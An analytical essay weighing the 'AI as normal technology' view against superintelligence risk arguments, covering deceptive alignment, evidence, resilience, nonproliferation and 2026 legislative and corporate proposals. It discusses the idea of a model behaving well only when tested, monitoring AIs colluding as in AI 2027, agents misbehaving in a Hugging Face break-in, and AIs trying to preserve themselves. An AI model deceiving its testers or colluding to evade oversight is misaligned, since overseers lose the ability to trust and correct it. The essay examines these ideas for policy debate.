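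The asteroid was always either on course to hit Earth or not. The 2 percent estimate reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance in the next decade, most of the uncertainty comes from decisions that nobody has made yet, so more research now is unlikely to remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it is unclear whether the true risk is zero, and further observation or research could settle the question. By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

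### The paperclip maximiser

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and nobody has told it when to stop. It works out that power would help it make more. Although nobody told it to harm anyone, it takes control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this story depends on doubtful assumptions about how organisations use technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Because organisations try systems in minor roles first, a system that took commands too literally would fail long before it could take over the world.

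This is a good answer to the fear of a very powerful machine with no common sense, but it doesn't help much with what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while people are testing it. Such a system understands what its developers want and does it until it has enough power to do something else.

Passing tests may not be reassuring if a deceptive system can recognise them. Suppose one system in ten is deceptive, and that a sound system always passes its tests. If a deceptive system passes each test 90 percent of the time, 20 passes in a row reduce the chance that a system is deceptive from 10 percent to a little over 1 percent. But if a deceptive system recognises every test and always passes, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the system passes.

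Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from earlier tests therefore depends on some tests that a deceptive system can't recognise, or on another way to catch it, such as examining its internals or monitoring it with other AI systems. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but expect existing safeguards, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure, to limit the damage from any system that evades detection. The AI Futures Project replies that AI can't defend people against AI if the defending systems are misaligned too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal.

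The group also doubts that companies will heed the early failures. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok followed an instruction to avoid political correctness by calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because the failure was obvious and Grok was only writing posts. But it also shows that a company may quickly put a system back into use after an obvious failure.

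A good record in one setting may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed that changing a model's instructions and software can greatly alter its behaviour. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of expert debates about AI, identifies a more basic disagreement about whether the historical pattern of developing countermeasures applies to risks from which nobody can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the robot depends on someone being there to redesign it.

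### Whether a speculative risk can wait

Astronomers responded to the asteroid before they knew whether it would hit Earth. An object probably more than 50 metres across with a more than 1 percent chance of impact was enough to activate two asteroid groups endorsed by the United Nations, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). One group coordinates observations and warnings, and the other plans space missions. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records a higher threshold, 10 percent, for planning on the ground. The response cost little at first and would have cost more if the danger had grown.

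Calling a risk speculative therefore doesn't make it a low priority. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the assumptions behind a catastrophe are true, and a 25 percent chance of the catastrophe if they are. The overall risk is 5 percent. Research might lower that estimate to zero by showing the assumptions are false, or raise it to 25 percent by showing they are true. Until then, the expected loss is the same as from any other 5 percent risk of an equally harmful event. Because research might settle the question, there is reason to fund it first, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers make reducing uncertainty a major aim.

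But astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question, and had almost eight years before the possible impact. Nobody knows which measurements would settle it for AI, or how much time there is to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that with existential risks, "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late".

The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction between speculative and other risks is incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war a probability of 0 or 100 percent, just as with the asteroid. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree widely about nuclear war, with a quarter putting the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less and another quarter at 40 percent or more. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

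*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts the distinction but puts AI on the other side, because the outcome depends on billions of future choices about how to use AI. AI risk probably belongs partly on each side. Research might show whether a particular way of training AI tends to produce hidden goals, just as astronomers used telescopes to answer the question about the asteroid. Whether a company under pressure would release such a system anyway is more like a question about war.

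The AI Futures Project also objects that setting speculative risks aside would be dangerous even if the distinction made sense. It cites an article from early March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described people who extrapolated the growth in Covid cases and feared a pandemic, and others who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. In the group's view, people with the second attitude are so uncertain about a danger that they act as if they were sure to be safe. Covid is a favourable example for this argument, as the group acknowledges by mentioning the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. There were also many earlier pandemics to learn from, but the group replies that people didn't treat Covid as a case with such precedents at the time, when they said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic.

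The same reply criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for not looking beyond the world of advanced but controllable AI that they describe. The AI Futures Project guesses that they expect a delay of 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between the Industrial Revolution and electricity, and argues that preparation would be worthwhile even then. Its examples are that people today wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, and used fewer antibiotics. These examples are somewhat selective because they rely on hindsight about which preparations would have helped, whereas someone in 1800 could hardly have written useful safety rules for power lines.

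Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to a reply in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), although they wrote it in answer to Derek Thompson. They say that acting before a harm has occurred is sometimes justified, but they want a stronger justification for it, especially when there is a less restrictive way to reduce the risk. This answers the charge that they would ignore speculative risks. But it doesn't explain how to decide when such a risk is large enough to justify a burdensome restriction, and they have already rejected basing that decision on expected-value estimates.

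### What matters more if AI is normal

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, other dangers become far more important than misalignment. They list growing inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, discrimination, surveillance, concentrated power, a weaker press and the erosion of democracy. These harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests and AI makes existing problems worse, even if AI systems have no goals of their own. The precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which crowded workers into cities with harsh conditions and provoked a reaction that helped to produce socialism.

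Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets similar priorities, arguing that extreme risks are possible but that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This is reasonable, but even a distant problem can be urgent if a solution would take decades to develop.

The AI Futures Project points out that these harms fail the tests Narayanan and Kapoor set for catastrophe. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect trust in society, and AI might even increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe research on the harms of social media as inconclusive. They can answer that inequality and surveillance have many precedents, so predicting them doesn't require assuming a kind of machine that nobody has built. That is a fair reason to believe in these harms, but it doesn't provide the reliable probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for elsewhere.

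The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh shows that gradual harms could also threaten humanity's survival. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently cripples civilisation, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions build up past a critical threshold. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might weaken trust in a government. The government might then fail to organise a response to a cyberattack on the power grid, leaving the country less able to cope with the next attack.

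Accumulative risk is hard to capture with expected-value reasoning, because assigning each disaster a separate probability leaves out how each one makes the next more likely. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh criticizes a model of humanity's chances of surviving AI on related grounds, arguing that it would have to be more complicated to include other mechanisms like this.

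Narayanan and Kapoor say their change of emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, but that her account of accumulative risk still depends largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. They worry instead about "the current path of capitalism", in which companies could do harm while acting legally and for ordinary reasons. They also think such harms are unlikely to be existential, though very serious.

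*AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls it astonishing that Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about capitalism than about a technology whose capabilities they expect to keep rising. They can consistently believe both, as long as people remain in control. The paper's objection about biological weapons is stronger, because an AI system wouldn't need goals of its own to help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this risk is real, but say that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that existing defences can be strengthened at each point.

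### What would count as evidence

Someone who fears loss of control has good reason to test what AI systems can do before anyone misuses them or gives them power. Such tests might check whether a model can break into a server, help with a pathogen or deceive its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these tests but want much more research into what happens after release. They complain that people know strikingly little about how criminals and other hostile actors use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm mostly from news reports, so it leaves out those that journalists don't notice or don't consider newsworthy.

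Proponents of the normal technology view claim that safety research neglects it. The AI Futures Project disagrees, saying that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Both claims could be true, because researchers can study bias in hiring software without learning anything about how fraudsters use chatbots.

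Tests of what a tool can do can mislead without records of how people use it. Software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and attackers could download it free. Defenders used the same software to find and fix the flaws, and they had better access to their own systems. Someone who looked only at the software's abilities might therefore have overestimated the danger. A better question is how much danger a model adds to what people can already do, which researchers call its "marginal risk". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the history of cybersecurity included some harm. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

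Records have the opposite weakness, because they cover only what has already happened. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones. Records may arrive late even for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument for slow economic change doesn't apply to misuse.

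More evidence might not bring the two sides together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that one group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can turn off if it misbehaves, while another sees it as an agent that may try to preserve itself. Experts in the first group knew less about alignment research. Reading it might make them worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read it. In the 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

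Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence is unlikely to resolve the two camps' differences, yet they call catastrophic misalignment a risk that research could resolve. Both claims can be true only if one side would reject the result or dispute its meaning. Astronomers could settle the question about the asteroid because they already agreed on how to calculate its path from their measurements. The two camps have no such agreement about AI. If a system passes a safety test, one side may conclude that it is safe and the other that it has learned to recognise tests.

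## What each view recommends to governments

People who expect a superintelligence usually want governments to limit the most powerful AI to a few closely watched organisations. Those who expect a normal technology usually want many people to have powerful AI, and want governments to focus on making society harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call limiting access "nonproliferation" and preparing for harm "resilience".

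### Resilience

Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm. A hospital that keeps paper forms and trains its staff to use them can still treat patients after a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launched it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Institute essay takes the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways to govern a new technology. A government can try to calculate the risks in advance, hold the technology back as a precaution, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or make society resilient. Marchant and Stevens think calculation and precaution suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to know before people use it. Liability suits it better, but victims may struggle to prove what harmed them, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience also requires early action, but a government can start without knowing which harm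 will come.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | Worth doing if AI becomes a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect society in general | Support for a free press, fair labour markets and democracy | Yes |
| Build knowledge and skill | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Yes |
| Prepare for particular harms | Early warning systems, reports of incidents, help for defenders who adopt AI | Yes |
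| Spread power | Open models, competition between companies, several regulators instead of one | It might make the system harder to control |

They also recommend the policies in the last row, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course is harder with open models than with separate regulators, which a government can merge again. Anyone can download and run an open model, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copies.

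Besides resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help useful AI spread, and they think rules can do this. In 2000, for example, an American law made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online trade. Clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

### Nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might restrict exports of AI chips, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open ones.

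Narayanan and Kapoor also see nonproliferation as a mindset that can influence how companies design AI. A developer might remove dangerous knowledge from a model, stop customers from retraining it, or rely on the model itself to screen out unsafe requests. Screening requests well requires more information about users, so the developer might give the model access to their search histories. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this gives AI more access and independence in the name of safety, which seems to work against the goal of preventing a superintelligence from gaining power.

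### Why splitting the difference may fail

A policy against one danger can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but those companies would gain power over everyone else. Open models would weaken the companies' power but would also let anyone run a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a compromise is unlikely to work.

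A compromise that only partly reduces the number of companies with a dangerous model could concentrate the market without doing much to contain the model. Suppose 40 companies have the model, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft within a year is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. Halving the number of companies reduces this only to 33 percent, while with three companies it would be 6 percent.

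Better security is one measure that doesn't force a choice between the two dangers. If all 40 companies improved their security enough to cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent each, the total would be about 4 percent, lower than with three careless companies. Better security would not, however, stop a company from misusing its own model or losing control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that people with very different values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their support for open models is doubtful by that standard, since they admit that this policy risks releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence.

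### The case against limiting access

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments couldn't enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. If that cost halved every year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $3 million five years later. Far more groups could then afford it, and inspectors would have far more data centres to watch. Criminals could ignore licensing rules.

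They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If thousands of products relied on one AI model, a single flaw could expose them all. A country that had relied on keeping a model secret would also be badly prepared if someone leaked it. If only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees could study those models closely enough to find the dangers.

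Their last objection is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the expectation of an uncontrollable superintelligence as one of these. This standard explains why they object more to requiring a licence to build models than to spending public money on defences, even if both would reduce the same risk. It is a demanding standard, because governments often have to act while experts disagree.

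The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the burden of proof belongs with people who say AI is unlike any earlier technology. But he thinks they rely too much on resilience. He would rather deal with what he sees as the root of the problem, the few investors and companies who profit from AI and already have too much power.

### The case for a ban

Resilience measures, such as keeping a stock of paper forms, work only if someone is left to recover. They would not help if a superintelligence took control, so people who think a takeover is likely want to prevent anyone from building one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. He has also called for an international treaty.

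A treaty would deal with an obvious weakness of stopping alone. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* describes a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in November 2026, where the former software engineer Zack M. Davis said that if only Anthropic or only the United States stopped, OpenAI or China would pull ahead. The protesters wanted a binding agreement between Washington and Beijing, modelled on the 1968 nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

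Both sides can cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and nine have them now. That is a good result if the aim is to slow their spread, but a ban on superintelligence might have to work every time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the treaty has needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI.

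That last claim is too strong for the most advanced models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the best AI chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Falling costs make it easier to copy last year's model, but the first superintelligence would presumably need more computing power than anyone had used before. Chip controls are therefore better suited to delaying a new kind of system than to keeping an existing ability away from criminals. If researchers found a method that needed much less computing power, the controls might do neither.

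American legislators have proposed a ban on superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Sanders's bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, adds that the legislation would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover systems well below those its sponsors fear most. Both bills were still in committee after the November elections.

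A reply to Miotti in Persuasion calls such solutions unrealistic and argues for government standards and testing instead. It adds that limits on AI could deprive people of tools they need against other threats, because the same AI that could design a deadly virus might design a vaccine against it. This is a good argument against stopping AI in general, but a weaker one against banning superintelligence, unless only a superintelligence could make the vaccine.

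### The exchange with Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted most of the normal technology argument about jobs but not the one about safety. Thompson thought AI poses dangers even its developers can't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They complain that Thompson doesn't say which rules he means, so they offer their own account of what makes a rule extraordinary. A rule may be extraordinary because it responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, because it restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses, or because it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They argue that the more of these features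 a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs.

By this test, they consider a voluntary agreement to evaluate models before release fairly mild, and export controls on chips modest. Requiring government approval for each new model would go much further. Congress's proposed ban would respond to expected harm and restrict companies that may never cause any, but it would at least go through ordinary lawmaking.

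People who see AI as a normal technology mainly fear that restrictions would keep growing. If adversaries can match the best models within months, a government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps where researchers may work. They ask supporters of extraordinary rules to say in advance how far those rules should go.

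People who see AI as a normal technology also cite past cases of government overreaction. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. These examples show that governments can overreact to a new technology, but they don't show that governments are overreacting to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Americans accepted more surveillance after the invention of dynamite.

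Narayanan and Kapoor openly acknowledge a weakness in their own proposal. Resilience needs new laws, money, and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the federal government isn't known for being good at any of this. They reject nonproliferation partly because governments can't enforce it, so the fact that governments have mostly failed to build resilience should count against their proposal too. Their best defence is that partial resilience still has value, since a government that protects only half of its hospitals still makes those hospitals safer. Nonproliferation no longer protects anyone once the knowledge it restricts has spread to half the world.

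### Cyber models for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair the flaws first. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

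Both companies limited who could obtain a powerful capability, which is nonproliferation. But the limits also build resilience if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Suppose attackers get a similar model six months after defenders do. A software company that fixes its flaws in two months is safe by then. A hospital that takes a year to install the fixes is exposed for six months, instead of the twelve it would have faced if everyone had received the model at once.

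Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricted access may help in the short run, and call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". They worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended and rarely get new tools first. They would pay security experts to look for flaws beyond those in technology companies' products, and use AI to test the systems of organisations that can't afford to test their own. Without such help, delaying wider access mainly benefits organisations that were already well protected.

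Their other objections apply only partly. When a company holds back its own product, the state isn't restricting anyone's freedom. But Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a defender, which gives two private companies considerable power over other people's security.

Restricted release also depends on how well the companies guard their models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems by late November. The number is evidence of effort, but it also suggests that the company's earlier defences were weak. For people who fear loss of control, limiting customers also does nothing about copies that run inside the company, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

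### What both camps endorsed

In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors agreed on several policies:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe to use.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training as well as at the end.
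- The law should better protect employees who report dangers, and outside researchers who test models.
- Governments should hire people with the technical expertise to follow AI progress and test models, especially where national security is at stake.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret gains from AI that does AI research, and information about new abilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

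The two camps want these measures for different reasons. *AI 2027* seeks warning before AI research runs out of control, while Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Both camps also agree that it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use them.

Agreement on audits leaves many details unsettled, and most of what an audit system would need doesn't exist yet. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed detailed audit rules for federal law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. OpenAI had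 published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal explained in detail how federal law would override state law, but said much less about how to measure danger or who would assess it.

The joint statement proposes audits during training. These could examine whether training had encouraged the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, a question that OpenAI kept out of the outside inquiry.

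### The reasons lawmakers gave

Few government decisions follow neatly from one view of AI. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to plan against catastrophe and to be able to shut the models down. Narayanan and Kapoor say the fight over it brought together people who doubted catastrophic risk, many of whom thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, ignored whether people used them in risky settings, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He didn't call AI a normal technology, and he agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

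California passed a milder law the next year, and New York followed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states now require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on the risks of their leading models. Someone from either camp could support these requirements.

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Most of its rules depend on how people use AI, with strict requirements for high-risk areas such as hiring and insurance. This is close to how governments regulate other technologies, though Narayanan and Kapoor think the categories are too crude. An insurer might use AI to refuse a claim or just to read a scanned form, and the two uses carry very different risks. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general models, and its preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves.

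The White House's September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the superintelligence view, but it mostly contains ordinary corporate governance measures, such as internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and President Trump has opposed binding rules.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the most detailed plan for slowing down in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which portrays legislatures as slow to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and automated research.

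By September, Amodei (2026) was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI had begun to help build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do. He thought that within six to twelve months such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democracies, and talks with China that would leave chip controls in place.

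Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, gives five principles for a federal law. His reasons come largely from the superintelligence view, but he calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", and his plan to hold back self-improving AI borrows a lot from the regulation of normal industries. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the principles in detail. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. An agency would set ability levels that no company could exceed without matching improvements in safety.

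Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produced a new leading model every four months, a 14-day wait would lose it at most about two weeks in every seventeen, and less in practice because it could keep using the previous model. The longer, 90-day wait would matter more if progress sped up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI matches the best human researchers in August 2027, far surpasses them in November and becomes a superintelligence in December. If each of the last two steps needed a new model, a 90-day wait before each would lengthen this period from about four months to about ten.

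OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal to cap how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the cap as safety methods improve. The proposal would measure intelligence by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity may also fail to reflect the abilities that matter most, because training by trial and error can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

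People who want a ban think all this is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's answer to Amodei: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing toward it itself, and that its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate".

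Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. This suspicion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated markets, and Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the November essay. Amodei would apply the rules only to the leading companies, let states set stricter ones, and keep companies liable for harm, which makes the suspicion harder to defend. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

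Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid being blocked. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes, which he expects to be very hard to get without weakening the bill. He sees better prospects for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, which both camps could support. He also expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls on chips, though Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities scarce.
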